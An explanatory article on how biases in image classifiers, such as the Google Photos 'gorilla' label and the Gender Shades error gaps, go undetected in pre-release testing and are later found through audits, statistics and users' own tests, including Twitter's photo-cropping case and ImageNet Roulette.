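# How biases in deployed image classifiers are found after release

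## What image classifiers do and what counts as bias in them

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black web developer in Brooklyn, found that the new Google Photos app had labeled pictures of himself and a friend "Gorillas", according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The app used an image classifier, a model that takes an image and returns one or more labels. Companies use such models to make photo libraries searchable, describe pictures to blind users, guess the age or gender of a face and keep nudity off their platforms. The labels are often correct. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) recounts that the same app had correctly sorted pictures of Alciné's brother's graduation. A classifier can be right about most photographs and still fail far more often on one group of people than on another, or make errors that are insulting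 to that group.

### From image to label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record colour and brightness at each point. The classifier multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, using a set of weights. Its makers train it by running many labelled images through the model and adjusting the weights until the outputs match the labels. The last layer produces one raw number, z, for each label on the model's list. Many classifiers then convert z into a confidence score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a z of 0 becomes 0.5 and a z of 4 becomes about 0.98. Companies usually print this score as a percentage.

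Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an image-labelling service called Rekognition. In an example from its documentation, the service's *DetectLabels* operation labels a photograph of a lighthouse by the sea as lighthouse with a score of 98.46, rock with 79.21 and sea with 75.06. The scores add up to more than 100 because a picture can contain several things and each label is scored separately. A photograph of a tulip is labelled flower, plant and tulip, each with a score of 99.06. A score of 79 means a 79% chance of being right only if 79 in 100 labels with that score are correct. This can be true across all images together but not for photographs of one group.

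An image classifier returns a label only if the label's score reaches a threshold, which in Rekognition is 55% by default. For a photo labeled lighthouse, rock and sea, raising the threshold to 80% keeps the lighthouse label but removes the other two. A higher threshold generally means fewer wrong labels and more missing ones. The same model can therefore return an offensive label in one product and not in another. If that label scores 54%, it does not appear at the default setting but does appear when a customer lowers the threshold to 50%.

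In a phone app, the classifier's maker chooses the threshold, and the user sees only headings and search results. The maker may also sell access through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send images and receive labels and scores, in which case the customer can choose the threshold. Amazon sells API access to its Rekognition classifier and also runs a consumer photo service, Prime Photos. It describes Rekognition as based on the same technology that its scientists built to analyse billions of images a day for Prime Photos.

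A third route is through another firm's product. HUMAN Protocol, a company whose platform gives people image-labelling tasks, built Google's content filter into its application to screen customers' pictures before workers see them. Someone whose upload is rejected by such a filter may not know whose model rejected it. The fault could lie in Google's scores or in the cut-off the other firm chose. Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems*, list six parts of a system where bias can enter or be found: the input, the training data, the model, constraints from third parties, the output, and the user who interprets it. An outside tester usually controls the input and sees the output.

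### Four products

Companies tend to sell several different products together. AWS's Amazon Rekognition Image, for example, offers general labelling, face analysis, explicit content detection and face comparison. What counts as an error is different for each.

General image labelling names what is in a picture. Microsoft draws its tags from thousands of objects, living things, scenes and actions. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this task, which it calls image tagging, involves selecting what is worth mentioning and leaving out the rest. A labeller can therefore go wrong by omission. In the paper's example, a photograph of women suffragists marching is tagged *people*, *walking* and *street*, and the tags are accurate but leave out what the picture is about.

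Face attribute classifiers predict a property of a person, such as gender or age, from the face. An older version of Microsoft's service returns a gender and an age for every face it detects. Amazon's returns male or female. AWS warns that this prediction is based on appearance in one particular image, so a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings might be classified as female. It also says customers should not use the result for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services. Katzman and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably tell gender from appearance, so a system that seems to get every case right has only been tested against labels that also assume this is possible.

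Content rating estimates whether a picture is fit to show. Google's version rates images in five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and customers can use any rating on the scale as a threshold for blocking. The sample response in Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* rates an image "likely" for violence and "possible" for racy. A customer who blocks everything rated "possible" or higher would block that image in both categories, while one who blocks only "very likely" would allow it.

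Face matching differs from labelling because it compares faces to decide whether they show the same person, rather than describing what is in an image. AWS distinguishes comparing one face with another, as in an identity check, from searching for one face in a collection. By default, Amazon's comparison service returns every pair with a similarity score of at least 80%, according to AWS. In *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018), AWS advised customers to use a threshold of at least 99%, and to add human review, wherever civil liberties were at stake. A company's error rate for face matching is weak evidence of how its labeller behaves, although thresholds work the same way in both.

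### Unequal error

Every classifier makes mistakes, but a mistake alone is not bias. Orphanou and colleagues quote Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against individuals or groups. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits of public algorithms, also distinguishes discrimination from misjudgement. On either account, a model that mistakes bridges for piers is inaccurate but not biased.

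In the first kind of bias, a classifier is wrong more often about some people than about others. For example, a hypothetical content filter might be tested on 1,000 photographs of people from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless photographs | 800 | 80 | 880 |
| Harmless, but the filter flags them (false positives) | 16 | 10 | 26 |
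| Explicit photographs | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Explicit, but the filter misses them | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| All errors | 27 | 12 | 39 |
| Error rate | 3% | 12% | 3.9% |

The filter classifies about 96.1% of the photographs correctly. The subgroup error rate, the share of one group's images that the system gets wrong, is 3% for group A and 12% for group B. The difference of nine percentage points is the error gap. Group B makes up only a tenth of the test set, so its higher error rate has little effect on the overall accuracy.

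False positives, or incorrect labels that the system returns, explain nearly all of the gap. In content rating, a false positive is a flagged image that contains nothing explicit. The filter flags 2% of group A's harmless pictures and 12.5% of group B's, but it misses explicit pictures at similar rates in both groups (11% and 10%). Using the same threshold for both groups can produce this result. If group B's harmless pictures tend to get higher scores, perhaps because the training images included few of them, more of them will exceed the threshold.

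Nobody could discover this bias from a single case, because the filter blocks harmless pictures in both groups and each blocked picture looks like an ordinary mistake. Finding the bias requires counting how often this happens in each group.

### Offensive labels

An offensive label does harm even if it appears only once. The word *gorilla* and a photograph of two friends are each unobjectionable, but Katzman and colleagues explain that pairing them is demeaning when the friends are Black, because there is a long history of dehumanising Black people by likening them to gorillas. They therefore distinguish performance-based tests, which compare how well a system works for different groups, from incidence-based tests, which check whether a bad label, or a bad pairing of label and image, occurs at all.

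Researchers call the damage in such cases representational harm, which is harm done by how a system depicts or names a group, even if nobody loses a job, a service or their liberty. Allocational harm occurs when people unfairly lose access to things like work, credit or housing. Katzman and colleagues sort representational harm into four types. A system demeans a group when it calls a religious community's wedding clothes a *costume*. It stereotypes when it labels female doctors *nurse*. It erases when it fails to find a *person* in a photograph of someone wearing a hijab. It reifies social groups, treating their boundaries as natural and visible, when it sorts every face into one of two genders.

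Accuracy counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much harm it does. Suppose a classifier mislabels two of 1,000 photographs, calling a husky a wolf and a Black woman a gorilla. Its accuracy is 99.8%, the same as if it had mislabelled two huskies.

There is some experimental evidence that people experience errors as more harmful when they reinforce a stereotype. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed randomly chosen participants image search errors that reinforced a gender stereotype, went against one, or were neutral. Women found the stereotype-reinforcing errors more harmful than men did, though certain errors that violated stereotypes bothered men more. The stereotype-reinforcing errors barely changed what participants believed or how they behaved.

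That last result fits poorly with the view of Katzman and colleagues that the harm lies mainly in a group's standing in society and so depends on what other people come to think. It does not refute their view, because exposure in an experiment is a poor substitute for years of seeing the same associations in every search engine and photo app, and a study of gender in image search cannot settle how people experience a racial insult. But the experiments support only the claim about felt injury, which is a reason to keep it separate from the claim about public attitudes.

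A classifier can produce offensive labels without making more errors for one group than another, and the reverse is also possible, so each failure needs its own evidence. The label in Alciné's screenshot was offensive regardless of how often the app made that mistake. The screenshot alone could not establish how often that was, or whether the app mislabelled Black users more often than white ones. The 2018 audit *Gender Shades* found large gaps in error rates between groups in commercial gender classifiers whose only outputs were "male" and "female", neither of which is an offensive word.

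Some unfairness fits neither description. Katzman and colleagues cite systems that tend to label men by their professions and women by their looks. None of these labels is offensive alone, and each may be correct, so the pattern doesn't show up in error rates. Finding the stereotype requires comparing the labels each group receives, whether or not they are correct.

### When the classifier is a general-purpose model

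The account so far assumes a model that scores each label on a fixed list. Such models are giving way to general-purpose multimodal models, which take images and text together and answer in words. Microsoft will shut down its Image Analysis API on September 25, 2028, and for most labelling tasks it now directs customers to the GPT series or to a managed generative service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Data Automation now supports synchronous image processing* (2025) advertises its own generative service for moderating users' photographs on social media and identifying products in shopping apps.

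Multimodal large language models are competent image classifiers, though not necessarily the best for sorting images into a fixed list of categories. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested several on 31,250 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, after correcting its labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken, got 82.4% right, while the best specialised classifier got 90.0%. GPT-4o scored 76.4% against the original labels, so mistakes in those labels accounted for a good part of its apparent error.

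Free text also makes errors harder to count. Even when given all 1,000 permitted labels, the models sometimes answered with something else, and Kisel and colleagues had to map each stray answer to the nearest label on the list. For one model, LLaVA-OneVision, this mapping raised measured accuracy from 53% to 63%. Anyone computing subgroup error rates must also decide how to map such answers, and that decision could create or hide a gap between groups. Offensive labels are also harder to anticipate. Katzman and colleagues already thought it likely impossible to list every bad pairing in advance, and a model that can write any word has no fixed list of labels to inspect.

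The change of design has not removed the old associations. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined a huge collection of web images and captions of the kind used to train such systems. They found that it disproportionately links men, and people whom their labelling tools perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related content. Simple counts of what appears together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in the widely used models CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images.

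Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five models that answer questions about images and found bias by gender, race, age or skin tone in all of them. The least biased scored 98 on a measure where 0 is the ideal. They also found that testers need to ask each question in several ways. A tester who uses only one wording may be measuring the effect of that wording along with the bias, a problem that doesn't arise with fixed-label classifiers because they aren't asked questions.

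## Why testing before release misses these failures

Companies test image classifiers before selling them, usually by running the model on labelled photographs kept out of its training and counting the share it gets right. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues surveyed 267 people who work on machine learning products. They found that 51% considered it at least "very" accurate that teams often discover serious problems only after release. An engineer on an image classifier told them that a team finds out "if someone raises hell online". The survey is old and recruited people through contacts and social media, so the 51% figure is not a reliable estimate for today's industry. But interviews from 2024 and 2025 found most of the same reasons why testing misses problems.

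### Averages over unequal groups

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports a 2017 test of IBM's gender classifier on portraits of members of parliament. The classifier was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The overall error rate is the average of these rates, weighted by each group's share of the test set. The table gives this average for the balanced test set that Buolamwini and Gebru built and for IJB-A, a US government collection of images of 500 public figures.

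| Group | IBM's error rate | Share of IJB-A | Points added | Share of balanced set | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 34.7% | 4.4% | 1.53 | 21.3% | 7.39 |
| Darker men | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.92 | 25.0% | 3.00 |
| Lighter women | 7.1% | 20.2% | 1.43 | 23.3% | 1.65 |
| Lighter men | 0.3% | 59.4% | 0.18 | 30.3% | 0.09 |
| Overall error | | | 5.1% | | 12.1% |

So the same model would score about 95% on IJB-A and 88% on the other set. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the 12.1% error rate, but the 5.1% is a calculation that assumes the group error rates would carry over to IJB-A, where pose and lighting vary more.

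An uneven test set also affects which errors a team fixes. On IJB-A's mix, removing every error on darker-skinned women would raise the score by 1.5 points, and removing every error on lighter-skinned women would raise it by 1.4. The two fixes look about equally worthwhile, although the classifier fails on darker-skinned women nearly five times as often. IJB-A contains only 22 darker-skinned women, and about eight errors among them are easy to overlook.

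Breaking the results down by group helps only if the testers choose the right groups. Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Context*, sent face photographs to four companies' age-estimation services. By race, Amazon's results looked fairly even: the average error ran from 7.2 years for white faces to 9.2 for Black faces. Then the researchers also divided the faces at age 60. For Asian faces, Amazon's average error was 4.9 years below that age and 20.0 years above it, and for the other three racial groups it was more than 15 years above 60. Across the four services, older faces did worse in 15 of 16 comparisons. (The exception was Face++, a Chinese company's service, on white faces.)

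Testers cannot divide a test set by every attribute, because the groups quickly become small. Dividing by two genders, six skin types, five age brackets and whether the person wears headwear makes 120 groups. If 6,000 photographs are spread evenly across them, each group has 50.

### Rare failures and small samples

A test set with few photographs of a group is most likely to miss a failure when the failure is rare. Suppose a classifier gives an insulting label to one in 20,000 photographs of some group, and the test set holds 500 photographs of that group. The chance that none of the 500 gets the label is (19,999/20,000)^500, or about 97.5%, so the test has about a 2.5% chance of revealing the problem. If users upload ten million such photographs after release, about 500 will get the label.

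A test with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is high. If the true rate is p and the test uses n images, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%, so the upper limit is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

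By the rule of three, if a classifier labels 500 photographs of a group without a failure, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, it would produce 60,000 insulting labels in ten million photographs. Lowering that limit to one in 20,000 takes 60,000 photographs of the group without a failure.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each photograph is an independent random draw from what users will upload. Twenty photographs from one wedding share the same faces, camera and light. If a failure depends on a person's face, 500 photographs of 25 people are closer to 25 independent trials than to 500.

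A large company will also hear about failures too rare to appear in any random sample of practical size. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, pointed out that with billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will surface.

### One answer per photograph

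A fixed-label classifier normally returns the same scores each time it receives the same file, but the answers of a general-purpose model that responds in words may vary. A test that runs each picture through such a model only once can miss an error that appears on one try in six.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a test can miss when it asks each question only once. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and more than half are about images. They come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times and received two scores. The ordinary score is the share of individual answers that are correct. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, so one wrong answer in 16 counts as failure.

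The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that was right 99% of the time, independently on each try, would get all 16 answers right only 85% of the time. But chance slips caused only about half of the shortfall, and the rest came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

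Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to improve it. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, but only 11 out of 324 on the other three combined. A tester who picked one of those three would have found almost nothing wrong.

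*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model can handle one picture and fail a near copy of it. Correct answers on a few pictures of a group are therefore weaker evidence of reliability for that group than they seem. The exam does not compare groups of people, and it includes only questions that at least one model had failed, so its scores do not measure how often models fail on ordinary photographs.

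### Test photographs from the same sources

Developers commonly gather one collection of photographs and split it at random into a training set and a test set. The split stops a model from scoring well just by memorizing the training photographs, but both parts lack whatever the collection lacks. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had put too few photographs of Black people into the collection that trained Google Photos. Any test set split from that collection would also have had too few.

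The world can also change after the images have been collected. In 2020, Google's labelling service identified a hand-held thermometer as a gun. Most vision systems had been trained on very few pictures of such thermometers at the time, according to Kayser-Bril in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*. Few people had reason to photograph one before the pandemic.

Face collections have a further problem, because their builders often select pictures with a face-detection program. MegaFace, a public set of a million images from Flickr, was built this way. If the detector misses some kinds of faces, the benchmark will not include them, and testing will not reveal a model's errors on them. Buolamwini and Gebru also discuss Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that was long the standard test for face matching, a different task from labelling. Researchers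 estimated that the set was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One system reached 97.35% accuracy on it, but its makers did not break that number down by race or gender.

A dataset meant to be diverse can still be unbalanced. IJB-A's makers avoided face detectors because they wanted geographic diversity, but lighter-skinned people still made up 79.6% of the dataset.

Practitioners describe the same problem. A data scientist told Holstein and colleagues that their team took in whatever data was available, without thinking much about whether it should. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. One had worked with American data that did not match Black people in Ecuador, and the model kept making mistakes on them.

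de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company, some of them on a face recognition project. Several had made an effort. They brought in people with different skin tones or tried to build a database that reflected Brazil's population. Others said they lacked data on underrepresented groups, and one admitted that the team had not properly tested large changes in lighting.

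### Accuracy counts every error alike

Accuracy counts an insulting label the same as any other mistake, so a developer can pick the worse of two versions without knowing it. If version A mislabels 500 of 10,000 test photographs, all harmlessly, and version B mislabels 450, including three people labeled as animals, B has the higher accuracy, at 95.5% compared with 95%.

Software sometimes makes this choice without anyone reviewing it. Lewicki and colleagues studied a Microsoft service that builds many candidate models from a customer's data and recommends the most accurate. They used tables of personal records, not images. On a set of German credit records, the recommended model and a fairer candidate differed by up to 12% in how evenly they treated men and women, and the researchers found fairer candidates that were almost as accurate. Google's equivalent service gave customers only the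 winning model, so they could not choose another.

Some practitioners judge fairness by accuracy. One, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, told Boufaied and colleagues that if accuracy is "greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Most of their interviewees did not share this view, and one compared false positives between groups. At the South American company, one participant checked for bias with overall measures such as accuracy, while another warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

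Teams that wanted better methods had few available in 2018. In a survey by Holstein and colleagues, only 23% of those asked said it was at least "very" accurate that they had fairness metrics, and only 20% said the same about running automated fairness tests. Several interviewees had searched the research literature for suitable measures and found none. Most published measures concerned who gets a loan or a job, whereas an image captioner's worst errors are often insults and stereotypes.

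### Cases nobody thinks to test

A team can test for insulting labels only if someone thinks of them first. One practitioner told Holstein and colleagues that everyone on the team collected whatever they could imagine being offensive and tested for it. Another team member said that nobody there had expertise in all types of bias, especially across cultures. Customers had complained that the product recognised celebrities from some countries but regularly misidentified those from others. The second team member could recognise Beyoncé but not a celebrity from Taiwan, and so could not choose the right photographs to add.

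The two former Google employees similarly said the company missed the gorilla error because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch. In a company where one employee in 20 is Black, a random group of 20 testers has a 36% chance of including no Black people, while a group of 60 has a 5% chance. Deborah Raji, a computer vision specialist then at the AI Now Institute, told Kayser-Bril in 2020 that teams at technology companies were overwhelmingly white and male, which made discriminatory results unlikely to come up during development. Engineers still learned of them mainly through complaints from outside.

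Testers also tend to focus on tasks that people would find hard, but models struggle with different ones. Kelly and colleagues found that people were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones. The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on visual ones. The researchers, a team at Google, relied on the public for ideas about what to test, starting from failures that users had posted on X and Reddit after new models came out.

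Often, however, somebody suspected a problem but did not look for it. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems thought they might have missed some. Only 21% said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it gave none. Most interviewees got no reward for work on fairness and often did it in their own time.

The newer interviews give little sign that this has changed. Participants told de Souza Santos and colleagues that pressure for quick results kept them from investigating bias in depth, and Boufaied and colleagues found that fairness often came second to deadlines, model performance and missing features.

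### Uses the maker cannot see

A company that sells a classifier through an API may know little about how its customers use it. Lewicki and colleagues imagine a face service that was built to check the identity of people opening bank accounts, and that a customer adapts to keep children off adult websites. Different errors matter for each use. A customer who screens teenagers might never notice that Amazon's age estimates went badly wrong above 60, while a company with mostly retired users would run into the problem every day.

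The customer is better placed to test than the maker, but may lack the photographs or the expertise, and the maker's documentation has not always helped. When Buolamwini and Gebru examined the gender classifiers of IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in 2017, none of the companies' documentation gave results on existing gender benchmarks, let alone results by group. The customer and the maker could each assume that the other took care of testing for bias.

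Lewicki and colleagues conclude that a maker who does not know who will use a service, where or how, can hardly make it work equally well for everyone. They doubt that some services should exist at all, such as the beauty scores that Baidu and Face++ sold, because there is no general standard of beauty to test them against. Their argument is convincing for unusual uses, but it is a poor excuse for the worst results in *Gender Shades*, because IBM could expect, without knowing its customers, that some of the faces would belong to darker-skinned women.

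### Automated searches for weak groups

Researchers have tried to remove the need to name a group in advance. Their slice discovery methods search a test set for clusters of similar images on which a model does badly. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) sets out the usual steps:

1. A program converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar images near one another. Some methods then shorten the list.
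2. A clustering algorithm gathers neighbouring images into groups, or slices.
3. The program ranks the slices by a measure such as accuracy.

A person then looks through the worst slices and tries to describe what the pictures have in common, such as stop signs in snow.

*Domino* (2022), which introduced one of these methods, defines success as finding, for every group on which the model does badly, at least one slice that identifies the group's members with a precision above a chosen level. Precision is the share of images in the slice that belong to the group. Researchers can apply this test in a laboratory, where they know the weak groups beforehand, but a company searching for unknown weaknesses cannot, because it has no list of groups to check against.

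*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. The researchers showed 15 participants slices from two leading methods, along with random samples of misclassified images for comparison. The model detected objects in everyday scenes. For each slice, participants described the kind of picture the model seemed to fail on. The researchers then found up to 40 photographs that matched each description and checked whether the model did worse on them.

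Participants were right more often with the two methods than with randomly chosen errors. But different people often described the same slice differently, and the number of pictures that fitted a description was not significantly associated with whether it was correct. This can happen because the methods deliberately gather errors. Twenty missed stop signs in the snow look like a pattern, but the data may also contain snowy stop signs that the model detected correctly. Anyone who uses such a tool therefore has to test the suspected group again on a fair sample.

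The methods have further weaknesses for finding bias against people. They can only group failures that are already in the test set, so they can't find failures on kinds of photographs it lacks, and the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A might be too few to form a cluster of their own. The embedding most often comes from the classifier under test, according to *Slicing Through Bias*, and if that classifier ignores some difference between people, its embedding may not separate them either. Some newer methods generate descriptions of the slices automatically, but *VISLIX* (2025) warns that these are often too general to capture subtle errors. Ranking slices by accuracy also gives an insulting error the same weight as any other.

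### Which failures were cheap to find

Much of this may sound like an excuse, because a developer who reads through a list of animal labels can guess which would be most offensive when applied to a person. Some of the failures were also common enough that a very small test would have revealed them. The table shows how many photographs of a group a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

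| Error rate in the group | Photographs needed |
|---|---|
| 34.7% (IBM, darker women) | 8 |
| 12.0% (IBM, darker men) | 24 |
| 7.1% (IBM, lighter women) | 41 |
| 0.3% (IBM, lighter men) | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 (hypothetical rare label) | about 60,000 |

One error doesn't prove a gap exists, but IBM's classifier would have made about 35 errors on a hundred photographs of darker-skinned women and probably none on a hundred of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru took all 1,270 of their portraits from government websites, and IBM could have done the same. Better testing would certainly have caught this failure, as well as the errors in estimating older people's ages if the test set had included enough older people.

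Companies have caught comparable problems when they looked for them. One team in Holstein and colleagues' interviews designed its test set to check for possible biases and found that its image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. Some years after the Google Photos incident, internal testers found that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company fixed this before users had the product, according to a person who spoke to The New York Times. Google knew by then to look for this failure, so the Nest case is better evidence that testing can catch a known failure than that it would have caught the one in Google Photos.

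US consumer lenders test their models knowing that regulators routinely inspect firms for discrimination, whether or not anyone has complained. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in this lending. Every interviewee at a firm covered by the lending laws described a dedicated fair lending team, and the firms always had a required testing procedure, though the details varied widely. Many sorted their models by risk and tested the riskiest most thoroughly.

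This suggests that incentives explain the lack of testing elsewhere more than technical difficulty does. But the comparison is limited, because a lender tests a few kinds of decision against characteristics named in law, while an image labeller may have thousands of labels, any of which could be wrong in a way nobody has listed.

The gorilla label is a harder case because nobody outside Google knows how often the app made this mistake, so it is impossible to say how many photographs a test would have needed. The former employees evidently thought that more testers would have found it, but they were speaking with hindsight. Even if the error was rare, Google could have searched for it instead of waiting for it to turn up in a random sample. It could have taken a large set of photographs known to contain people and no apes, and sorted them by the model's score for "gorilla". Any photograph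 near the top would have been a warning, even if its score was below the threshold for showing the label. Such a search needs plenty of computing but hardly any human labelling, so 60,000 photographs would have been a reasonable number. Better testing would probably have caught the failure, provided that the photographs included enough Black people and somebody had thought to check that label.

Even a careful team would miss other failures. Testers will not sort photographs by a label's score if they have no reason to suspect that label. They also cannot photograph objects that are not yet in common use, or foresee every country and business where customers will run the model.

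## How users and affected people notice and document failures

Users often catch failures that a maker's tests missed, because they bring their own photographs and know when a label is an insult. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this activity in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and analysed several real cases. In an everyday audit, people come across a harmful output while using a product, then try to understand and test it, which they can do without knowing how the software works. DeVos and other researchers later studied the process through interviews, diaries and workshops, and found that people's own experience of prejudice strongly guided where they looked, according to Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*.

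Shen and colleagues divide a user-led audit into four phases. Someone notices a problem, word spreads, people propose and test explanations, and the operator may fix the problem. Real cases often skip a phase or return to an earlier one.

### Photo previews on Twitter

The best-documented case concerns the program that Twitter (now X) used to crop photos for previews. It divided each photo into a grid and scored each point for saliency, meaning how likely people were to look there. Because it returned no labels, it was not a classifier. It then cropped the photo so that the highest-scoring point stayed inside the preview. If two people stood far apart, only one of them might appear.

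On September 18, 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed Madland, who is white. He changed the order and orientation of the images, and the preview still showed his face. This made it unlikely that the program simply favored one side of a picture.

Other users repeated the test with their own images. One popular version put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long picture, with so much blank space between them that the preview could show only one. The preview showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom. Because many people used the same two faces, they could compare results and argue about the cause. One user thought the program was responding to the contrast between bright skin and facial features. Another suggested darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's to test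 whether a smile or a pair of glasses was responsible.

Some users also doubted the evidence. One pointed out that a single example could not establish a systematic bias. Another ran 92 trials using portraits with plain white backgrounds from a research collection, the Chicago Faces Dataset, and the crop favoured Black people over white people. The margin of error for that many trials is about ten percentage points, so the test could not settle whether the crop was biased. But it raised the possibility that the famous examples might depend on something other than skin colour alone.

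Repeating the Obama test added less evidence than it seemed to, because the program always cropped the same file the same way. A thousand people who uploaded one picture had together run one trial. To learn more, they needed to test new pairs of faces, chosen before anyone knew the result.

Twitter apologised publicly, and in a blog post on October 1 it explained how the program worked and acknowledged that it could do harm.

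### What Twitter found when it measured

Three Twitter employees then ran the larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnic group. They used 621 pictures of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. For each of the six possible pairs of groups they did the following:

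1. They drew one picture at random from each group and joined the two side by side, filling any difference in height with black.
2. They ran the saliency model and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point.
3. They repeated this 10,000 times and calculated how often each group won.

If the model treated two groups alike, each would win about half the time. With 10,000 draws the margin of error is about one point, so a share above 51% is unlikely to be chance. White women won against Black men 63.5% of the time. Across all the comparisons, the model strongly favoured women over men and less strongly favoured white people over Black people, although the original complaints were about race.

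The race result also depended on how the test was run. When the researchers scored each picture separately and compared the highest scores, instead of joining the pictures first, women still had an advantage over men. But among men the advantage switched from white to Black faces, and among women the advantage of white faces shrank. Yee and colleagues suggest that the model responded to contrast. Most of the celebrity pictures had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. This would also explain why the user's test on white backgrounds had the opposite result. They call the explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity.

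The program used only the highest-scoring point, which made small differences in score matter more. Two faces in a group photo often had nearly equal scores, but the program always chose the higher one, and everyone who shared that photo spread the same crop.

Users had also complained that previews showed women's bodies instead of their faces. The researchers checked 100 pictures of each gender, choosing tall ones where the crop might land on something other than the head. For each gender, the crop missed the head in at most three pictures, usually landing on a badge or the number on a sports jersey. They call this check preliminary, and it is too small to rule out a rare failure.

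The measurement only partly supported the complaint about race and gave little support to the complaint about women's bodies. Yee and colleagues still recommended that Twitter stop using saliency to crop pictures. They argued that equal rates would not remove the harm of a machine deciding who is worth looking at, and that people should control how their own photos appear. In May 2021 Twitter removed the program, let users post pictures in any standard shape and showed them the preview before they posted. It later opened the old code to a public bias bounty.

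This reasoning is sound for a feature that users could easily do without. It would be harder to apply to a classifier that describes pictures to blind users, because removing it would take away something they need.

### ImageNet Roulette

Most products hide much of what a classifier produces. The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford built ImageNet Roulette to show people the labels a classifier gives them. It began as part of a physical exhibit in March 2019 and opened to the public online in mid-September. Visitors uploaded a photograph of themselves, a friend or a public figure. The site marked each face it detected, displayed the label that a classifier trained on ImageNet gave that person, and included a button for sharing the result.

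Some visitors found their labels racist or sexist, and others were amused. One visitor reported that the site had called them "clown, buffoon, goof, goofball, merry andrew". Twitter activity peaked at 617 tweets on September 18. Paglen and Crawford closed the site on September 27, saying it had proved its point. The project and the attention it drew led to the removal of about 600,000 images from ImageNet, according to Li and colleagues.

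The makers designed the site to expose the problem, so nobody had to discover it. The results showed that offensive labels for people existed in a collection that many researchers used, and that a classifier trained on it would apply those labels to real faces. Showing this did not require an error rate. The site was not evidence about any company's product, because a company could leave those labels out or set a threshold that hid them. One participant thought the project was better once people understood that it exaggerated a real problem for effect.

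The uploads were also harder to compare than the Twitter pictures. Most visitors tested a portrait of themselves, so two portraits with different labels usually differed in pose, lighting and clothing as well as in the person's race or gender. A visitor could show that a label was offensive but not why the classifier had assigned it.

### Who does the work

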